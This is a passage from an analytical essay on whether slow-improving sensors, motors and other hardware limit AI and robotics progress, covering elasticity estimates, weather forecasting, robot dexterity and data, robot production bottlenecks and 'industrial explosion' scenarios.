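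Jones and Tonetti's history of the American economy also shows that an economy can get round a weak link by moving tasks from workers to machines. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task. But if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. These figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the figures are roughly right, slow hardware will matter less wherever designers can move work from hardware to software.

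#### How uncertain the elasticity is

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), a study of AI research, shows how hard the elasticity is to measure. It estimates how easily researchers and computing power replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58 when counting raw computing power, which means the two inputs are strong substitutes.

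They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

Both estimates use only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

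Anyone who estimated the elasticity for robots would face the same choice of how to measure computing power. A robot's computing power has grown enormously in operations per second, but much less in how many times a second it can run the best model of the day.

### A slower exponential is not a straight line

If sensors and actuators are strong complements to computing, and capability grows only as fast as motors improve, then capability doubles every 22 years. This is still exponential growth, so it does not follow that progress is linear.

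Exponential and linear growth differ little over a short period. A quantity that grows exponentially at k = 0.031 rises 1.86-fold in 20 years, while one that gains 3.1% of its starting value each year rises 1.62-fold. After a century, the increases are 22-fold and 4.1-fold. Calling bottlenecked progress "roughly linear" is therefore a tolerable approximation for the next decade or two, but not for the longer run.

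When inputs are strong complements, capability follows the path of the slowest one. If that input does not improve, capability levels off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, lets users add a fixed input such as land or natural resources. Capability would grow linearly if hardware improved by the same amount every year, but the long records of physical technologies mostly fit an exponential better.

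The other way to get linear progress is to assume logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of what the machine achieves adds one point to its score. The score then rises by 0.045 points a year if motors are the bottleneck and by 0.48 if computing is. Progress is linear in both cases because of the logarithm, and the bottleneck affects only the rate. Evidence that motors improve slowly is therefore not evidence that progress is linear.

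Growth can accelerate despite a bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation helps produce new ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, economic growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, so the model must stop being realistic before then. This explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last bottleneck tasks.

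### Mathematics needs no new hardware

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the claim that an intelligent machine has to observe and act on the world. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*. Its model used an average of about three hours of computing per problem. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026. One is a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time under a suitable outside force. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones.

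None of this work required a better camera or motor. Computing takes up nearly all of each cycle of the loop, so a faster computer speeds up the whole cycle by almost as much. Cryptography is similar, because an attack on a cipher is a calculation that a computer can test on messages whose keys are known.

Software already controls payments, power stations and factories, so an AI that can attack or protect it has large effects through hardware that other people have installed. A defender of the argument might reply that a theorem changes nothing until somebody uses it, but that reply is weak for computer security. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could have let a user with limited access take fuller control of a machine.

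Making and running more computers also requires factories and power stations, but the measured growth of computing already reflects how fast the chip industry could build its factories and improve its machines. Counting these limits again as a separate bottleneck would be a mistake unless they become tighter than before.

Some obstacles remain even when no physical hardware is involved. Jones, in the working-paper version of his essay, notes that computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. Better sensors would not have helped. Slow progress on such tasks is therefore not evidence of a hardware bottleneck. Rapid progress in mathematics also does not prove that every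 kind of thinking will improve as fast.

### Experiments take time

Physical processes limit the speed of experimental science. Amodei writes that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years. Kelly argues that simulating cells would not remove the delay, because researchers would still have to test the simulation against real cells.

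These delays are partly caused by biological processes that do not speed up at all, which is a different problem from hardware that improves by 3% a year. Slow instruments are not the main cause. The number of base pairs a laboratory can sequence per dollar has improved almost as fast as computation (k = 0.293), but cells divide no faster than they used to. A better microscope or robot arm may allow more experiments at once without making any of them shorter.

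Kelly and Amodei disagree mainly about how many experiments a discovery needs. Suppose each round of a project takes one week of analysis and three weeks of cell growth. If AI makes the analysis instant, each round still takes three weeks, and the project takes three quarters of the original time. If the AI also chooses experiments well enough to halve the number of rounds, the project takes three eighths of the original time. Kelly's argument is about the length of each round, while Amodei hopes for fewer rounds and many projects run in parallel.

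Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. He thinks enough talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Some also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

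The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because biologists learned how the bacterial system finds and cuts DNA from experiments in the years just before they turned it into a tool. Hindsight makes it easy to underestimate how much of a delay was due to missing data. Skilled researchers may also make several discoveries because they have better laboratories. Amodei's evidence supports the view that intelligence speeds up biology, but the factor of ten is a guess.

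He also distinguishes the short run from the long run. At first, a very intelligent AI would often have to wait for slow experiments. Later, it might develop methods that replace an animal study with a test on cells, or help build a larger particle accelerator. In terms of the production function, the elasticity is low at first and rises with time, though some limits, such as the speed of light, are fixed.

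Medical trials also cause delays, but they take years partly because of regulation and the need to protect patients. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials limit how soon a new drug can help anyone, but they treat this as a reason to ask how to make testing faster. If regulators changed the rules, medicine could speed up without any improvement in sensors or actuators.

### Hardware that only has to be good enough

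For many tasks, hardware only has to pass a threshold, but the production function assumes that better hardware always adds something. Ordinary cars, for example, had good enough engines, brakes and steering decades before any computer could drive one in traffic.

If a task requires hardware quality H to be at least H*, the machine achieves nothing until H reaches H*. After that, performance depends only on the computer and its software. The hardware is still necessary, but its slow improvement no longer holds back growth.

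Human history partly supports this idea. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet have far more power over their environment. Hands and eyes that hardly changed were good enough for an enormous growth in ability. But much of that growth came from microscopes, engines and machine tools, which are better sensors and actuators. The human body was capable enough to build these tools, but people could not have replaced them by thinking harder.

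People's hands could also serve as an AI's actuators. Forethought describes workers who wear cameras and microphones and receive instructions from an AI. It estimates that workers could become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold, rounded down, without any new robots.

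The estimate is probably too high. Its factor of three comes from the gap between average firms and the best ones, but the best firms may also have better equipment or more profitable products, which an AI's advice would not supply. Forethought expects the gain to run out because people can work only so efficiently, after which further growth would need better robots.

The threshold idea makes slow improvement more serious for tasks that today's hardware cannot do. If a motor has 90% of the power per kilogram that a task needs, it will reach the threshold in about three and a half years at k = 0.031. If it has half, it will take 22 years. Better chips alone will not shorten the wait, but a new design or better software could by lowering the power the task needs.

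A robot's hardware can be good enough for one job but not for another. For example, a battery that is good enough in a factory may be too heavy for work far from a power supply. If hardware improves by 3% a year, robots may become capable of only a few more jobs each year, but better software can quickly improve their performance in every job their hardware already allows.

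## Whether computing can make up for slow sensors and actuators

Better software can allow a job to be done with lower-quality hardware. In his 2008 slides, Brooks calculated that the number of instructions per second a dollar could buy had grown 1.45-fold a year (k = 0.37). A robot maker that kept spending the same share of its costs on computing would therefore have about 40 times as much computing power after ten years. He proposed using computation in place of mechanical precision wherever possible, so that robots would become cheaper as computers improved.

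### Correcting a cheap arm

Brooks's example was a robot arm with a spring between each motor and its joint. An ideal spring pulls back with a force

F = −s × x

where x is the distance it has stretched and s is its stiffness. The computer measures x, calculates the force, and moves the motor until the force is right. Such an arm can control how hard it pushes without precise gears.

A cheap spring does not follow the formula because it has hysteresis, which means that its force depends on whether it is stretching or relaxing as well as on its length. Suppose a spring pulls with 10 newtons while stretching and 8 while relaxing at a certain length. A controller that assumes 9 is always wrong by one newton, but one that tracks the direction of movement can use the right value. Brooks's low-cost springs had very large hysteresis, but a simple model accounted for almost all of it, and the robot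 could calibrate the model itself. A $100 computer the size of a stick of gum did the calculations for every joint. Brooks also showed a force-controlled arm that cost $150.

Software can correct only errors it can predict or measure. It can compensate for a spring that always behaves the same way, but not for a gear that slips at random. It also cannot make a motor stronger or keep it cool under a heavy load.

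Brooks later tried to sell the idea through Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008. In 2012 the company launched Baxter, a two-armed factory robot with springs in its joints and a price of about $22,000. Brooks recalls in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that it sold thousands of robots, counting both Baxter and a later model, but the company closed in 2018. Companies can fail for many reasons, but Baxter also cost far more than $150.

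By 2025 Brooks expected much less from falling prices. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he guesses that today's machines for moving everyday objects are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. At 1.45-fold a year, the price of computing falls that much in less than four years. The two views are compatible because software can remove the cost of precision only once, and the motors and frame still have to carry the load.

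Brooks's comparison of robot vehicles from 1979 and 2005 shows a much larger gain, a 10,000-fold increase in the distance covered in six hours. That growth could not last, because the 2005 vehicle averaged 33 kilometres an hour, and continuing to double the distance every two years would have required 48,000 kilometres an hour by 2026. Software can improve a machine quickly until the machine reaches the limits of its hardware. After that, progress has to take another form, such as driving for longer without a mistake.

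### Pratt's eight drivers

Gill Pratt, who ran a robotics competition for the American defence research agency DARPA, expected a similar but broader effect. *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015) compares robotics to the period half a billion years ago when animals rapidly diversified, perhaps because they had evolved vision. It lists eight technical drivers. Five were growing exponentially: computing performance, local wireless communication, the internet, data storage and the world's total computing power. The other three were better tools for designing and making machines, better energy storage, and more efficient electronics. Pratt thought that two newer technologies, deep learning and cloud robotics, could turn these drivers into a cycle of explosive growth. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and cloud robotics lets robots share data and computing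 over a network.

Growth since 2015 has been as uneven as his list suggests. At the measured rates, computing per dollar for AI chips has improved about 80-fold in eleven years, and energy per kilogram for lithium-ion cells about 1.5-fold. Deep learning has transformed robotics. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts from a foundation model, which learns from large and varied data before engineers adapt it to a task. Growth in useful robots has been more limited. Amazon has deployed over a million robots, but most have little autonomy.

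### Getting more from existing measurements

Weather forecasting shows how far software can make up for a lack of better sensors. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model whose three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's path, strength and wind extent are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Gaining that extra day would ordinarily take about ten years of progress.

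The gain required no new satellites. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the model on weather records since 1979 and a database of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model describes the atmosphere on a grid with points 28 kilometres apart, which Google DeepMind calls 100 times coarser than the traditional models for storm strength. A smaller version with points 111 kilometres apart also works well, and the researchers do not fully understand why. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on a single AI chip.

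The European weather centre ECMWF has used a method much like Brooks's correction for a cheap spring. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second AI system that learns the errors ECMWF's main AI forecast usually makes about a storm's strength. The correction uses only information already in the forecast. On 2025 storms kept out of its training data, it performed about as well as the leading systems.

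Old records are not enough to make a forecast, however, because the model also needs an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Weather centres produce this by combining a recent forecast with new readings from satellites, weather stations and other instruments, a process called data assimilation. Alet and colleagues' model starts from ECMWF's estimate, which uses readings from within three hours of the starting time. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) argues that relying on such estimates limits both the speed and the accuracy of AI forecasts, and *HealDA* (2026) lists several leading AI models that rely on them.

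Some of this limit also comes from software. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports another jump in accuracy from training directly on high-quality observations, such as those from weather stations, which avoids errors that data assimilation introduces. The stations already existed, but earlier AI models made little use of them because they are far apart.

Better software helps less where few measurements exist. Alet and colleagues also predict the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds, but they left this out of their published tests because there are too few observations to check it. A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) asked whether patterns from the well-observed North Atlantic might make the model less accurate for storms in the Indian Ocean. Existing observations were enough for an extra day of warning, but they came from more than 40 years of investment in sensors, and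 each new forecast still needs new sensor readings.

### What a falling apple can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people use only a tiny part of the information in their observations. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a world of very intelligent people who receive pictures from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit a second. The first picture has about four million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. After three pictures, they have worked out much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

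Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and a webcam frame has millions of bits. But repeated information rules out nothing more, and data unrelated to a quantity cannot help estimate it.

The computational physicist titotal (a pseudonym) argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* (2023) that these exceptions are decisive. In titotal's account, two frames might show that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, and three might show that it accelerates. Each later frame adds less, because it mostly confirms what the earlier ones showed.

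The frames also cannot show why the apple falls. The ground might push or pull everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives an acceleration ten times too small, but the correct value makes no practical difference.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple with several billion times the force of that attraction.

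To measure this attraction in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from long records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight passing close to the sun. titotal concludes that an AI with the same data could discover these laws much faster than people did, but could not discover them without the experiments.

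At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by computer programs that contain neither theory of gravity. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* objected that such programs are much more complicated than physics. The objection is reasonable because Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner gives simpler explanations more weight. It helps defend the claim that the AI would think of general relativity, but not the stronger claim that the AI could tell from the video whether the theory is true.

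Information theory has a general rule for such cases. Let X be a fact about the world, Y all the measurements available, and Z anything a computer calculates from them. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. More computing can bring the left side closer to the right, but it can never make it larger. The hurricane records contained a great deal of information that older models had not used, whereas the apple video contains almost none about how gravity changes with distance. Y also includes everything the computer has learned before. An AI that has read physics textbooks could recognise gravity from one frame, because it would be relying on Cavendish's measurements.

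### What robots could do in 2026

For a robot, the equivalent of a weather archive is a large collection of recorded movements. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed how well training on such collections worked for 14 tasks, considering reliability, speed, cost and whether the robot could handle new objects and places. The table gives nine of the tasks.

| Task | Stage of development | Time compared with a person | Success |
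|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | commercial use | about the same | over 99% |
| Inspecting structures underwater | commercial use | no comparison given | probably well over 99% |
| Delivering food | pilot projects | no comparison given | high, but wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
| Sorting packages | works in the laboratory | 4 times | 95% |
| Folding basic laundry | works in the laboratory | 5 times for towels, 10 or more for jeans | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for harder items |
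| Inserting keys, laces and other small objects | serious limits | 3 to 5 times | often low or unclear |
| Taking out the rubbish | serious limits | about 10 times | no full attempt |
| Cooking simple meals | early research | 2.5 times for a sandwich | mostly unclear |
| Assembling furniture | early research | no full attempt | no full attempt |

Some of the figures come from companies' own demonstrations, and the warehouse success rate comes from interviews with roboticists, but the pattern is clear. Robots that move around are in commercial use, while most robots that handle objects are not, except for simple jobs in controlled places. Rivière and Denain explain that a 10-centimetre error can be harmless when a robot is crossing a room but not when it is reaching for a glass.

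They consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Most demonstrations use a robot trained only for the task and setting shown. This may be acceptable in a warehouse, which a company can design around its robots, but not in a home, where people buy new pans and move the furniture.

Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task. Rivière and Denain consider this less serious because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer hours only partly make up for the slowness. A 20-hour day is 2.5 times as long as a person's eight-hour shift, so a robot that takes 10 times as long would do a quarter of the person's daily work. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

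Results from later in 2026 show faster progress on transfer. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that the startup Generalist announced in August that its latest model could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. Another startup, Skild AI, soon announced that its model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. These are the companies' own announcements. Robots at work were less impressive. In May, a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to put each box into a chute and needed five minutes of training for every new product, though its maker said newer versions were twice as fast.

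Success rates also depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford University's latest AI Index for a failure rate of about 88% on household tasks, far worse than the laundry results.

### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation can help show whether hardware or software is limiting a robot. A person watches through cameras or directly and moves the robot's arms by remote control, so a human brain replaces the robot's software while the arms and hands stay the same. If the operator can do a job, the hardware is good enough for it, but if the operator fails, the cause may be either the hardware or the remote controls.

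By this test, the hardware is already good enough for many jobs that robots cannot do by themselves. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks to guests at an event in October 2024. Understanding AI reports that people were apparently controlling them, because the robots were physically capable of a bartender's work but lacked the software to do it on their own.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson listed 15 tasks for humanoid robots, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Most would be easy for an eight-year-old. Three and a half months later, the startup Physical Intelligence had robots that could do 10 of them. Its staff had first done each task many times by remote control, so the robots' arms and grippers were capable of all ten. The model trained on recordings of those sessions succeeded only 52% of the time. Much of this unreliability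 must therefore come from the software, though the operators' failure rate is unknown.

The robots were also slow, taking 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, partly because of their hardware and controls. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Even with a person controlling the robot, each example took an average of 2.7 minutes, while doing the job by hand takes seconds. A model that copies these slow movements will also be slow, however fast its computer is.

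An experiment in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi et al., 2024) separates the effect of the gripper from that of the rest of the robot. People arranged cups with their bare hands, with a simple hand-held gripper, and by controlling a robot arm remotely. The task took roughly twice as long with the gripper as with bare hands, and more than three times as long again with the robot arm as with the gripper. Together, these factors could explain why a robot takes six times as long as a person, even if its software has no faults.

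Motors can move fast enough when the task is simple. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds. The fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Running is easier to control than handling objects, because the ground does not move or change shape when the robot touches it.

Better software can do little to extend how long a robot works before its motors overheat. Researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system to control a humanoid's whole body remotely, and its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes. Unitree's G1 could once carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to rest for at least half an hour. It now works for 5 to 15 minutes per 10 minutes of rest, so it still spends 40% to 67% of its time cooling down. Software could choose movements that heat the motors less, but it cannot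 remove the heat. The newsletter notes that Unitree builds its robots to be cheap, so more expensive ones may do better.

### Whether robots need touch

In 2008, Brooks listed abilities that robots still lacked: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social skills of an eight-year-old. Language models have since far exceeded his language target. In his 2025 essay, he argues that the same kind of learning will not soon give robots dexterity, because developers are training them on the wrong data.

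His argument starts from the successes of machine learning. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all relied on data that people already knew how to record and transmit. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla therefore train their humanoids mainly on videos of people's hands, which leave out the forces and sensations that guide the hands' movements.

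Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took four times as long, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the force in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Touch sensors for robots have improved slowly, and Brooks expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable.

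Holson used to agree. Brooks's essay quotes his list of the weaknesses of teleoperated training, which includes no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist, and crude finger control. Holson thought a robot would have to sense force to open a lock with a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots then did both using cameras alone, and more video demonstrations were apparently enough to make this possible. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with vision and simple grippers.

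The results show that these particular tasks can be done without touch sensors, but not that the robot is as dexterous as a person. It took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Rivière and Denain point out that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks. The woman with numb fingertips was slower by a similar factor. The two cases are so different that the match may be chance, but both suggest that vision can partly replace touch if the task is allowed to take longer.

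Amazon's Vulcan, the warehouse robot that works at close to human speed, supports Brooks's view. Amazon introduced it in 2025 as its first robot with a sense of touch. It uses force sensors to judge how hard to push and grip, though they are much cruder than a human fingertip. Vulcan's arms are also designed for a single job, so touch may explain only part of its speed.

### The shortage of robot data

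Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less data on handling objects, and online videos do not fill the gap because they do not record forces or exact joint movements.

How long it takes to close the data gap depends on how fast companies can collect data. In November 2025, Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, over 3,000 times what Generalist had. Collecting that much would take about 1,700 years at a constant 10,000 hours a week, but about ten years if the rate doubled every year. The comparison is loose because a model doesn't learn the same amount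 from an hour of reading as from an hour of handling objects, and nobody knows how much data a robot needs.

The variety of training data seems to matter more than the total amount. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues found that robots' performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time in new places. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence trained a bedroom-tidying model in about 104 homes, and that in new homes it performed almost as well as a model trained in those homes. These results suggest that transfer may need far less data than Goldberg's comparison implies,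 at least for simple tasks.

General intelligence does not remove the need for this training. Researchers at Anthropic tested how well language models could control robots. The models handled objects much better when they gave instructions to a vision-language-action model than when they controlled the arm directly. A vision-language-action model is a network already trained to turn camera images and words into arm movements. The combined system usually did worse than this network alone. But newer language models were better at recognising when a movement would fail, and the best ones helped with tasks that the network could not do alone.

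### Self-driving cars and digital tasks

Self-driving cars don't face some of these problems, because their motors, brakes and steering are good enough and they avoid touching things. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares their progress with that of AI on digital tasks. For Tesla's driver-assistance system, it uses drivers' reports of how far the car goes before they have to take over. It converts distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures happen at random, with an average of m minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/m). The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which this chance is one half, which is m × ln 2.

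| Quantity | Doubling time | k |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months | 1.4 to 4.2 |
| Tesla's self-driving time horizon | about 20 months | 0.42 |
| Power per kilogram of electric motors | 22 years | 0.031 |

Self-driving has improved much more slowly than digital skills but about 13 times as fast as motors, so slow improvement in motors clearly does not determine how fast self-driving improves. The k for self-driving is close to that for AI chip performance per dollar (0.40), which may be a coincidence.

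The Tesla data are rough, since drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead but does not publish the figures needed for comparison. Understanding AI reports that Waymo now operates in 11 cities. It attributes the slow spread of driverless cars partly to rare situations that are hard to prepare for, and also to legal opposition and the work of running a fleet.

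AI can also lag on digital tasks, which don't depend on physical sensors or actuators. In March 2025, AI systems using a computer through its screen or web browser had a time horizon about 50 times shorter than in software and mathematics, although it was growing at a similar rate. In one of the two tests of computer use, more than 75% of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

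## Whether automation can speed up the physical side

Slow progress in motors limits how good each robot can be, but factories can make more robots. The total work robots can do grows at the rate their number grows plus the rate each robot improves.

Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of four-legged robots made each year doubles every 10 months, a growth rate of 0.83. If each robot improved only as fast as its motors (0.031), the work that a year's new robots could do would grow at 0.86, almost entirely because there would be more of them. Extra robots help when they can share the work, as in a warehouse, but they don't make up for an ability that each robot lacks, such as the sense of touch needed to thread a needle well.

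### How many robots factories make

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.39 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 0.25 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 0.20 |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 0.08 |

These figures are from Denain and Rivière, and the doubling times cover 2022 to 2025. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026) reports that factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in use rose 9% to 5 million, and at that rate it would double in eight years.

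The six-month doubling for humanoids is a weak guide to the future. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing. If the trend continued, factories would make about 16 million in 2030, but the research firm Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026).

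Even current counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and over 22,000 from two research firms, and a count of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone from a Chinese industry alliance. By Smart Analytics Global's count, shipments rose from 5,100 to 19,100 in a year, so they were still doubling about every six months. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops, where humanoids serve or guide visitors. Factories and warehouses were still running trials.

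### What limits production

A sudden rise in demand can speed up production. When the Second World War caused one, annual growth in American fighter-plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and in Soviet tank output from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. Denain and Rivière calculate that a similar boost would cut the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots, and to 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. But wartime governments could order car makers to build weapons, and even they needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry.

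New factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and more than two years in the West, though Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

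Precision gears limit robot production more than any other part. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so the entire supply would equip 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, and if production doubled every six months, it would reach that level in two and a half years. Denain and Rivière expect gear output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. More dexterous hands could use up part of that increase, because they might triple the number of gears in each robot.

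*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) cites financial analysts who name different bottlenecks: planetary roller screws (which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push), touch sensors and some torque sensors. Each robot company also designs its machines differently, so suppliers have to make small batches of many different parts. The two studies differ on which part will run short first, but both list precision mechanical parts and sensors. Cameras are plentiful because factories already make 7 billion a year.

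Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could certainly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people still design, build and run the factories.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's 2025 note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, drops this assumption. It describes an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, in three stages:

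1. AI directs human workers, which raises output once, by perhaps a factor of ten.
2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot copies itself, but a group of factories can together make every machine the group contains.
3. Tiny machines build products at the scale of atoms. Small things can copy themselves quickly, as bacteria do in hours, but this stage is much more speculative.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than rapid growth in AI's cognitive abilities, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them costs more to collect. They also expect it to be slower. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, whereas making millions of robots takes years.

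By one estimate, the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of the two derivations of this figure starts from American manufacturers, which add about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value became new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

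The other calculation estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of quickly building new factories raises this to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one. But the note's appendix ends with "a few years", so the estimate is less precise than "about a year" suggests.

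Growth would then accelerate, because cheaper robots can multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of a robot to halve with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take 18 months in total, and the three after that take nine months. These periods add up to six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …), at which point the formula gives infinitely many robots, as Moravec's equations gave infinite computer speed. A physical limit has to stop the growth before then. Forethought suggests that this limit is energy, and that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each.

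### The estimate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. Binder combines the American tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, then

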